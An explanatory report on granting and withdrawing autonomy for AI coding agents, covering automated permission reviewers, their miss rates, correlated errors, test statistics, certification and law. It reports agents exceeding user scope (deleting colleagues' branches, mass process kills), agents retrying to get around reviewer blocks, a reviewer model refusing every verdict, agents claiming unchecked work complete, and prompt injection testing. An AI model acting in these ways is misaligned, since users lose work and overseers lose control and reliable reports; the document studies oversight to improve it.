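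Some details of the study limit how far its results apply to the products as people use them. Yang and colleagues set Codex to request approval for commands that change something inside the sandbox, which by default would run without review. The 93% therefore measures the reviewer's judgement on commands it doesn't normally review. They tested Claude Code's own reviewer, not the server-side checks that many sessions now use. Results also varied between runs. When Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A developer who tests each model only once could easily mistake that variation for a difference between the models.

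### Stronger reviewers and more information

Using a more powerful model may not fix a reviewer that misses too much. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in April that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding what the user wanted, but Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain on requests with an open scope. When they replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. A larger Qwen model missed 26 of 35 actions instead of 25.

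Claude Code seemed to be the exception. When Opus 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action whenever its reviewer gives no verdict. On 224 authorized actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, so the miss rate alone would have been misleading. The refusals may have been a formatting problem, since Yang and colleagues apparently avoided them in another test by renaming one field. Anthropic now lets users choose the reviewer's model, so someone who picks the strongest model available could run into this problem.

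More information about the target didn't help by itself either. Yang and colleagues had nine models review the same 227 actions under a common procedure. The models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions when they saw only the request and the tool calls, and 62% when they also saw tool outputs. Once the request stated its scope, they missed 9% without tool outputs and 2% with them. A tool output might show that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, but that helps only if the reviewer knows colleagues' files are off limits.

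Claude Code hides tool outputs from its automated reviewer, which makes out-of-scope job cancellations harder to catch. The cancel command contains only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. With the scope stated but outputs hidden, the models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when outputs were visible. Anthropic accepts this tradeoff to protect against prompt injection. The benchmark doesn't show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, because nobody planted hostile text in what the reviewers read.

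Codex's reviewer had a different weakness. It combines two ratings: how far the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the effect was small or reversible. This largely follows OpenAI's policy of reserving strictness for serious harm, but a user who wants the agent to stay within scope even on small matters would count all 16 approvals as failures.

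### Judging a command by what it does

A reviewer can also fail because the text of a command doesn't reveal its effect. The command `make clean` runs instructions stored in a project file, which could delete temporary files or the source code, depending on the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewer called Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container with the network off, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

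Caper was tested on two benchmarks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER has 682 tasks in which an agent causes harm if it carries out a reasonable request carelessly. YoloFS-Ext has 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each is paired with a safe task that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
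|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode barely helped against hidden harm, as one would expect from a reviewer that can't see inside the tool. The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same harness, agent and reviewing model. But they compare designs rather than the product customers get, because the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, and the reviewer was GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's own model.

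Running the command to observe its effects worked better than having a model predict them. Predicting the effects from the command and the files involved reduced harm to 3.9%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% when the effects were observed. Observing them added only about half a second for each approved command.

Caper would help little with the branch clean-up. The deletion can't reach the server with the network off, so the report would show an attempted connection but not which branches would have been deleted. If the network were on, the branches would be gone before the reviewer could assess the deletion. The method is better suited to damage to local files, which a snapshot can fully undo.

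### Putting a new model in front of the reviewer

A reviewer's miss rate is measured on the actions that a particular agent proposed. Given the same 128 requests, the agent in Codex proposed 84 out-of-scope actions and the agent in Claude Code proposed 24. A new model may propose more or fewer, and may propose different ones.

The reviewer's miss rate can rise even when a new model is safer. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer misses 10% of obvious oversteps and 50% of subtle ones. The old model makes 16 obvious and 4 subtle oversteps per 1,000 actions, so 3.6 get through, a miss rate of 18%. The new model makes 1 obvious and 4 subtle oversteps per 1,000 actions, so only 2.1 get through, but the miss rate is 42%. A developer who required a miss rate below 20% would reject the safer model.

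The choice of agent can affect harm more than adding a reviewer does. With no reviewer, Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of the SABER tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 52.7%. Auto mode lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's rate only to 14.8%. A good score for the reviewer therefore doesn't justify admitting a model that often oversteps. Auto mode's success with the planted commands in Anthropic's tester study is little help in judging how it would perform with a particular model, because no agent had proposed those commands.

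Recorded actions are still an easy place to start. A developer can collect the actions a new model proposes on a fixed set of tasks and pass them to the existing reviewer without running them, as Yang and colleagues did. This would show whether the reviewer recognizes the kinds of overstep the new model makes, but not what the model does after a block. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials it receives, but another model might get the same result by editing a file that no reviewer checks.

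Only complete runs with the reviewer switched on capture both the proposals and the reactions. The numbers to compare between models are the share of tasks that end with a change the user didn't authorize and the share that end with the job done. For the pairings in the November study, 13, 54 and 24 out of 128 tasks ended with an unauthorized change.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published that number for ordinary work, broken down by model version. Anthropic's 17% is based on 52 actions, and Anthropic doesn't say which models proposed them. Its default reviewer has since changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Codex's reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking in April and GPT-5.6 Luna in the November study. For the branch clean-up, a developer could give the new model the vague request 300 times, in test repositories where some branches belong to colleagues, and count how often a colleague's branch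 gets deleted. If that never happened, the true rate for similar requests would probably be below 1%.

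## Turning test results into a decision

Testing leaves a developer with several separate numbers: how often the model oversteps, how often planted instructions take it over, and how often the reviewer misses a bad action. A simple formula combines them into the harm that a setting is likely to let through:

harm that gets through = actions taken × share that are harmful × miss rate × severity

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month for one team. Of these, 20 (0.2%) are harmful, and each one that goes ahead takes two hours to repair on average. A reviewer that misses 17% of the harmful actions lets 3.4 through, which take the team 6.8 hours to repair. People who miss 86%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, let about 17 through, which take about 34 hours.

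The miss rate has to include harmful actions that nobody reviews. Claude Code's reviewer generally skips edits in the working folder, so a harmful edit there counts as a miss. The formula leaves out false blocks, so the developer has to weigh them separately.

### Errors that go together

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the terms are unrelated, and they often aren't. In an invented case, a model makes 90 obvious oversteps, which cause an hour of damage each, and 10 subtle ones, which cause 20 hours each. The reviewer misses 5% of the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones. With the average miss rate of 12.5% and the average severity of 2.9 hours, the formula gives about 36 hours of damage. Calculating the damage separately for each kind and adding the results gives about 165 hours. A developer should therefore apply the formula to one kind of action at a time.

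Severity varies even more in practice. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode caught the commands, but if it had missed them, they could easily have done more damage than wrongly deleting thousands of scratch files.

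The agent and its reviewer may also tend to make the same mistakes. If the agent takes "clean up old branches" as permission to delete from the server, a reviewer from the same company may well read the request the same way. The formula needs the reviewer's miss rate on that agent's own mistakes, which could be much higher than its miss rate on commands a tester wrote.

Research on test questions suggests that the problem is real. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Neither paper tested permission decisions, but Claude Code and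 Codex both normally pair an agent with a reviewer from the same developer.

Using another company's model as the reviewer would probably help somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), where pairs of models judged the same claims, mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the blind spot. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The remaining errors were at least as correlated as before, so the improvement came from better accuracy.

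People can also miss the same commands the reviewer misses. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode missed 116 of the planted commands. The testers blocked 6 of those, compared with the roughly 16 they would have blocked if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's. Adding a person behind the reviewer therefore stopped even fewer commands than the testers' low overall catch rate would suggest.

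### How much worse a new model could be

In the same study, people missed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116, about one eighth as many. A new model in auto mode would therefore do as much harm as the old one did with people approving its actions if it proposed 7.8 times as many dangerous commands, assuming severity and the reviewer's miss rate stayed the same. Allowing only for sampling error, that break-even multiple could be anywhere from about 6.6 to 9.3.

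The choice of miss rates makes a much larger difference. The table shows the break-even figure for several combinations of rates from earlier tests.

| | Reviewer misses 11% (planted commands) | Reviewer misses 17% (real overeager actions) | Reviewer misses 54% (requests with unstated scope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People miss 86% (Anthropic's testers) | 7.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| People miss 40% (Yan's participants) | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

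These combinations are rough because the tests used different actions and different people. A figure below 1 means auto mode would let more harm through than human approval even with the old model.

Two- or threefold differences between models are common. In Qu and colleagues' Claude Code tests, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 2.3 times as often as MiniMax-M2.7. In Wu and colleagues' tests without a reviewer, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm 2.7 times as often as GLM-5.3-Flash. A margin of 7.8 would be large enough to cover either difference, but a margin of 2.3 would not.

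The margin also shrinks if agents do more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If their agents also take 25% more actions, the break-even figure falls from 7.8 to about 6.3.

### What zero failures can show

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. This limit is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

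Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios 10 times each on each Claude model in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Treating all 720 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. But a model that ignores a trick once may ignore it every time, in which case the other nine runs add almost no information. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%.

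The right figure depends on how similar runs of the same scenario are. Statisticians divide the number of attempts by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 720 attempts count as about 379 independent ones, and the limit is 0.8%. With 0.5, they count as about 131, and the limit is 2.3%. Developers can't estimate the correlation from a result with no successes, so a cautious developer would use 4%.

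Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like those 72, and not to new ones such as Rehberger's.

Published results of zero are also hard to compare. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result covered repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's counted tasks with up to 30 tries at each, and Google's counted challenges with 5 to 30 tries at each. The paper also points out that a reported 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't necessarily mean nothing went wrong.

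A developer can set a limit on the failure rate and then calculate how many trials it needs to show that the agent's rate is below it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) puts the requirement at 299 trials without a failure for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%, both with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the requirements rise to about 473 and 4,740. At five minutes per trial, 299 trials run one after another take about a day, and 2,995 take more than ten days.

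Smaller tests can easily miss a rare failure. If a model fails once in 1,000 trials, a test with 313 prompts will show no failures 73% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites in that paper has 2,100 prompts, which is still too few to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

All of these figures assume that the test resembles real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks, warns that such certificates hold only under assumptions that audits don't test. If a developer ran 2,995 tidy-ups of small test projects, the results would be good evidence about small test projects but might not apply to the projects users actually have.

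### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions probably comes from 9 misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. If the team in the opening example has 20 harmful actions a month, about 2 to 6 of them would get through.

Suppose the developer had decided to accept a miss rate of up to 20%. The measured rate is below that, but the interval extends well above it. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, classifies such results as inconclusive. An agent passes only if the whole interval is on the right side of the threshold and fails only if all of it is on the wrong side.

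The measured rate of 17% is therefore inconclusive against a 20% limit. If the rate stayed at 17%, Anthropic would need a sample of about 700 overeager actions instead of 52 to bring the top of the interval below 20%. Such actions are hard to collect because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it.

### Four decision rules

The developer still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues put this question at the centre of their procedure but leave each company to answer it with its own risk assessment. Whatever rule a developer uses, it should write the rule down before seeing the results.

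Different rules can lead to different decisions on the same evidence. Suppose a new model does the branch clean-up 600 times in auto mode, and 9 runs end with an unauthorized change. The previous version had 6 such runs out of 600, and agents whose users approved each action had 30 out of 600. In one of those 9 runs, the new model deleted the only copy of a colleague's work.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
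|---|---|---|
| No worse than human approval | 1.5% against 5.0% | Pass |
| No worse than the previous version | 1.5% against 1.0%, but the true rate could be anywhere from half to four times the old one | Inconclusive |
| An absolute ceiling of 2% | 1.5%, with an interval from 0.8% to 2.8% | Inconclusive |
| No irreversible loss without a person's approval | One loss | Fail |

To decide on its new default, Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user answering permission requests. This is a good test because it compares auto mode with what users would otherwise do.

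But a poor baseline is easy to beat. A developer could lower it further by writing unclear permission prompts or by asking so often that people stop reading, and it may also fall as better models make users complacent. Because the baseline is an average, auto mode may beat it and still be worse for people who read every command.

Comparing a model with its previous version takes less work, because the developer can run both on the same tasks. It also catches regressions that an average over all models would hide. Small differences take many runs to detect, though. According to *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), it would take hundreds or thousands of runs of each recovery action to identify the best one when their success rates differ by 5 to 10 percentage points. Reliably telling a 2% rate of unauthorized changes from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 runs of each version.

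A developer can exploit this by requiring only "no significant difference", since a test with very few runs will almost never find one. A sounder rule requires evidence that the new rate exceeds the old one by no more than a stated margin. Even then, a rate that rises 10% with each release more than doubles after eight releases, so the developer should also compare each new model with a fixed older one.

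An absolute ceiling doesn't depend on how bad the alternatives are, and customers can work out what it means for them. If the ceiling is 0.1% of sessions, a company that runs 5,000 sessions a month should expect up to about five bad ones. But whether a model passes depends heavily on the test. On Qu and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 would pass a 2% ceiling in OpenHands and fail badly in Claude Code. The unit matters just as much, because one bad action in 1,000 is a far looser limit than one bad session in 1,000.

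The case for a separate rule on irreversible actions is that the other three rules let many small successes offset one permanent loss. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by whether someone can undo them. Drafting code for a person is fully reversible, merging it is semi-reversible, and changing access permissions or deploying to production is irreversible. They also set floors, minimum conditions that an agent must meet however good its average results are.

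Claude Code already has a rule of this kind for some actions. To send private data outside, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule protects the data only if users don't respond by switching to bypassPermissions.

Such a rule is most likely to fail when actions are misclassified. An agent can cause an irreversible result through steps that each look reversible, for instance by editing a configuration file that controls a live system. A backup that nobody has tried to restore can make a deletion look safer than it is. If the developer classes too many actions as irreversible, the prompts return and people stop reading them.

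It is probably best to apply the irreversible-action rule first and then, for the remaining actions, compare the agent acting alone with a human approving each action. Comparing the agent with its previous version is more useful for detecting a decline than for setting the standard, because the previous version may never have been shown to be safe enough.

### Certificates and gates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as UK AISI, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

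To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, though minor updates might get a faster review.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's autonomy level through "assisted evaluation". The agent attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls short of a threshold, a person starts approving and rejecting its actions, then gives more help in each round until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level.

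This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to finish. If it were used alone, the agent that tidied a folder by deleting the only copy of some login details could qualify for the highest level. Counting unauthorized changes as failures would fix much of the problem.

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) of Intel propose a more detailed scheme for coding agents. They studied 45 sessions with a coding agent. In an estimated 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code, nothing checked the work after the last edit. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 186 of them (57.8%) without a check in between.

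Their scheme has five levels, each with a gate that sets the evidence an agent needs to enter it.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Propose code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with approval | A record of which edits actually succeeded, and a report to the user on unchecked work |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval at each step | Every claim of completion verified or flagged, unchecked work within a set limit, and no secrets in stored records |
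| L3 | Run several sessions and agents that build on one another | The exact version of every file passed between sessions, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
| L4 | Merge and deploy code within set policies | Signed records of where each output came from, independent tests of finished tasks, a log that others can replay, and automatic revocation if results get worse |

An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one class of task and could lose it automatically. For example, if a model upgrade pushed the measure of unchecked work past its threshold in repeat tests or real use, the agent would drop to a lower level without waiting for a committee to decide. This suits model-by-model decisions well, because a new version would not automatically keep the old version's level.

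The evidence for the scheme is thin. All 45 sessions came from one developer using one product. Only 42.2% of completion claims were backed by a check, far below the 95% proposed for L3. The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof of completion. Khan and K S acknowledge that gates from L2 upward need the check's result.

The gates also measure whether someone checked the work, not whether the user authorized it. An agent could exceed its instructions, run the project's tests and hand back work that counts as verified. To catch this, a developer would have to add a gate for overreach.

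### What the law requires whatever the scores

Good test results don't override legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight, as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

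- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it safely

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. An agent with an automated reviewer could comply if a competent person can monitor the agent and stop it. Approvals from a person who doesn't read what they approve would be poor evidence of effective oversight.

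The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 26, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

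These duties don't apply yet. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the model inside an agent might count as a significant change, so a developer should check whether it does before upgrading.

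The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the EU postponed the dates partly because technical standards were late. By then the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Using a coding agent to delete old branches in an ordinary software project probably isn't a high-risk use, but the same agent could fall under the rules if a company used it to screen job applicants.

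In April 2026, US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their model risk guidance, as Hsu and colleagues note, and directed banks to their broader risk practices. The guidance therefore doesn't require approval for a bank's agent. A bank would still be wise to require a person's approval for payments and regulatory filings, which Hsu and colleagues class as irreversible.

### A one-page written case

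A developer should be able to explain the reasons for a setting on one page. Hsu and colleagues offer a good example in their Agent Reliability Profile, which states a falsifiable claim about one deployed agent and records where each piece of evidence came from, what the claim leaves out and which changes would void it. They distinguish between claims a company only asserts, claims it has tested itself and claims an independent assessor has tested.

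Anthropic's August post has several of these elements. It states a claim, describes the tests and names two of the outside firms. But it gives no confidence intervals, and most of its results don't separate one model from another, so it makes a case for auto mode in general, not for any particular model on the eligible list.

The template below uses invented results for the branch clean-up.

| Part | What to write | Example |
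|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model, harness, reviewer and actions covered, the highest acceptable failure rate, and the changes that would void the claim | With model X, reviewer Y and harness version Z, the agent may delete local branches without approval. Fewer than 1% of clean-up sessions will destroy the only copy of someone's work. Deleting from the server still needs approval. A change to the model, reviewer, harness or tools voids the claim. |
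| Tests | The tasks, number of runs, failures and unfinished jobs | 300 runs of a vague clean-up request, each in a different test project containing at least one branch with no other copy. No such branch was lost. Nine runs left the job unfinished. |
| Uncertainty | The confidence limit and the assumptions behind it | The 95% upper limit is 1.0%, if the projects are independent and resemble real ones. |
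| Untested conditions | Situations in which the result may not hold | Sessions longer than an hour, planted instructions, fallback models and projects with several thousand branches. |
| Who checked | Who ran the tests, who reviewed them, and who is accountable | The product team ran the tests. A separate team rescored 50 runs. Nobody outside the company checked the results. The head of product signed the case. |

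## Widening and withdrawing autonomy after release

After release, a developer has to keep deciding whether to widen, maintain or reduce an agent's autonomy. A written case describes one version of a product, and Claude Code changes nearly every working day. Real use also reveals failures that no one tested for.

### How auto mode spread in 2026

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the default for nearly all Claude Code users in six months.

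| Date in 2026 | Who gained auto mode | New safety results from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Team plans, as an optional preview | Tests of the reviewer, including 10,000 staff tool calls and 52 overeager actions |
| By 3 April | Enterprise plans and API customers | None found |
| By 1 May | Max plans | None found |
| 18–22 May | Pro plans | None |
| Late May | Outside clouds, for customers who switched it on | None found |
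| 10 July | All users, as a finished feature | None found |
| 14 August | Pro, Max and Team plans, now as the default | The tester study, flagged sessions, and attacks by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs |
| 28 September | Every plan and provider, as the default | None |
| Late October | Most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, as the default | None found |

The April and early May dates come from Claude Code Digest (2026), a personal log of changes to the product's documentation. Its writer thinks cost set the order, because each review uses tokens and a Pro subscriber pays a flat rate. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced access for Pro plans without any safety results. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.156 to v2.1.158 Major Updates* (2026) reports that auto mode on third-party clouds at first worked only with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and that customers had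 to set a variable to get it. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the variable requirement in July.

Only two of the nine steps, the launch and the first change of default, therefore came with new evidence. Going without it is defensible for some of the other seven. A Max subscriber probably uses Claude Code much as a Team member does, and the mode was still optional. Making it the default is a bigger step, because it also reaches people who never chose it. Anthropic did its most extensive testing before the August change. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that this change took effect on the 14th.

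The September change had weaker support. Anthropic had announced it in August, to give administrators time to prepare, and relied on the same results. Anthropic's changelog shows that Sonnet 5.5 became the default Sonnet model on its API on 28 September, the same day as the change, so many sessions got a new default mode and a new agent model at once. Anthropic hadn't released Sonnet 5.5 when it published the August results.

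The October change went further beyond the available evidence. In an update to the August post, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps and that the post's data are specific to Claude Code. People use the other apps for email, documents and websites, where mistakes are quite different from deleting a branch. The system card's browser tests in Claude Cowork are relevant, but they cover prompt injection, not overreach.

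Organizations with the HIPAA configuration, which is meant for health data protected under US law, are an exception. Their sessions still start in Manual mode, although users can switch to auto mode or even bypassPermissions. Anthropic doesn't explain the exception in its documentation. The exception may reflect legal caution more than a judgement about the models, since the same models run with and without the HIPAA configuration.

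Anthropic also loosened its advice to users. At launch, it recommended running auto mode in isolated environments. In the August post, it doesn't repeat this recommendation and asks users only to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

### Utah's staged approach to prescribing

Utah has widened an AI system's autonomy by a different method. In October 2026 it let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

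1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and later reviews cover a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, because a clean record on blood pressure tablets is little evidence that the AI will renew antidepressants correctly. A coding agent could earn autonomy in the same way, with separate counts for local deletions and deletions on a server.

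The counts are modest evidence. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 acne patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. With none among 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These limits hold only if the physicians notice errors, and a doctor who has approved many acne creams in a row may be no more alert than a programmer who has approved many prompts.

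Sampling catches repeated errors much better than isolated ones. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including any particular bad renewal. If the AI keeps making the same mistake, about ten patients on average will have received a bad renewal by the time one turns up in the sample.

Auto mode also rolled out in stages, but the stages determined which customers could use it. Nobody had to approve an agent's first 100 deletions before it could make later ones alone. Utah's method would be hard to copy exactly because coding actions vary far more than acne prescriptions. A company could approximate it by keeping approval for one kind of action, labelling the first few hundred cases, and then moving to review after the fact.

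Utah's permission also expires unless someone decides to continue it. The state's agreement with Doctronic lasts 12 months (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), and the acne pilot lasts one year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Auto mode has no end date, so it continues until Anthropic decides to withdraw it.

Despite the staging, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot in April. The state replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added three more pilots in October, including the acne pilot.

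### Withdrawing autonomy from one session

Within a session, Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, and permission prompts return. Users can't change these thresholds. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt, so the withdrawal of autonomy may last only until the first approval.

Three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be unrelated false alarms. At the March false-block rate of 0.4%, independent errors would stop three given harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million tries. But the errors tend to be related. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks context about the customer's infrastructure, and such a reviewer may block every version of the same legitimate step. A session may therefore fall back to prompts because the reviewer is badly informed, even though the agent is behaving well.

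The thresholds also allow an overeager agent several attempts. If the reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions and each attempt is independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts gets through. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that has blocked one version of a command will usually block the next.

In March, Anthropic ended a non-interactive run, where nobody is there to answer a prompt, once it reached either threshold. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. A false alarm no longer ends a long job, but an agent that keeps trying to get around the block has more chances to succeed. OpenAI chose the stricter option for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues write that it stops a run after repeated denials to make the agent less likely to game the reviewer.

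Returning to approval prompts makes little sense as a safety measure if people are the weaker check, as they were in Anthropic's tester study. People may give more attention to a prompt that follows three blocks than to a routine one, but Anthropic hasn't published results for such prompts. Refusing the action is safer, and since 6 November Claude Code has had a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a person, while the agent continues its other work.

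### Withdrawing autonomy from one model version

Anthropic would take auto mode away from one model version by removing that version from the eligible-model list, and sessions with it would then start in Manual mode. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have let a released model version run with little approval in Claude Code or Codex and then withdrawn that permission because of how the model behaved. No documented case turned up, and Claude Code's changelog from 25 September to 10 November records no removal from the list.

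On 29 September, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for non-interactive runs on outside clouds or with usage reporting switched off. On 16 October it returned them to Manual mode, where an action that needs approval fails unless the customer has arranged approval in advance, and gave no reason for the change. The reversal reduced the default autonomy of these sessions whatever the model, but customers can still choose auto mode for them.

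Another reversal concerned reviewers. Customers can choose which model Claude Code uses when it needs a Sonnet model, and that choice also applied to the reviewer. Since 2 October, the reviewer that runs within Claude Code has used the older Sonnet 5 if the customer chose Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic doesn't explain this either. The change fits Yang and colleagues' November finding that Opus 5.5 refused to give verdicts in the reasoning stage, though the two may be unrelated.

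OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model and gave the model's behaviour as the reason. Among cases with that stated reason, this is the closest to reducing a model's autonomy after release. But the model was in limited use by staff, not in a public product, and OpenAI withdrew the whole model instead of reducing its autonomy.

The lack of cases may mean that no eligible model has behaved badly enough. Developers may also find it easier to strengthen the reviewer, as Anthropic did after Apollo's attacks, or to replace the model. When Fable 5.2 came out in November, Claude Code immediately moved Pro and Max users who had chosen Fable 5.1 to the new version. A developer that can replace a model within weeks has little need to demote it, and never has to state publicly what would have justified a demotion.

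Companies can restrict models without waiting for Anthropic. Since 25 September, administrators have been able to block named model versions, or allow only the exact versions they list, so that a new release stays blocked until someone adds it. Blocking a model entirely is cruder than removing it from auto mode, but it gives a company time to test a new version first. The automatic demotion in Khan and K S's scheme would be more precise, though it is still a proposal.

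### Turning auto mode off for everyone

Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers. Sessions that would have started in auto mode then start in Manual. Once a session receives the signal that auto mode is off, the mode stays off until the session ends, even if Anthropic restores the feature before then. The documentation describes the switch as temporary but gives no conditions for using it.

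Administrators have a similar switch for their own organizations. Before version 2.1.251, turning auto mode off did not affect sessions already using it, so an overnight job could have stayed in auto mode for hours. Sessions now leave auto mode when they receive the new setting. Anyone who builds an off switch should check that it works on sessions already running, because those are the ones that most need stopping.

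Turning auto mode off for every user could backfire, because some would respond to the return of prompts by switching to bypassPermissions, where no reviewer checks anything. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because prompt fatigue was driving its engineers to do that. A company that turns auto mode off in an emergency should therefore block bypassPermissions as well.

### Taking back one kind of action

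California made a narrower withdrawal on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

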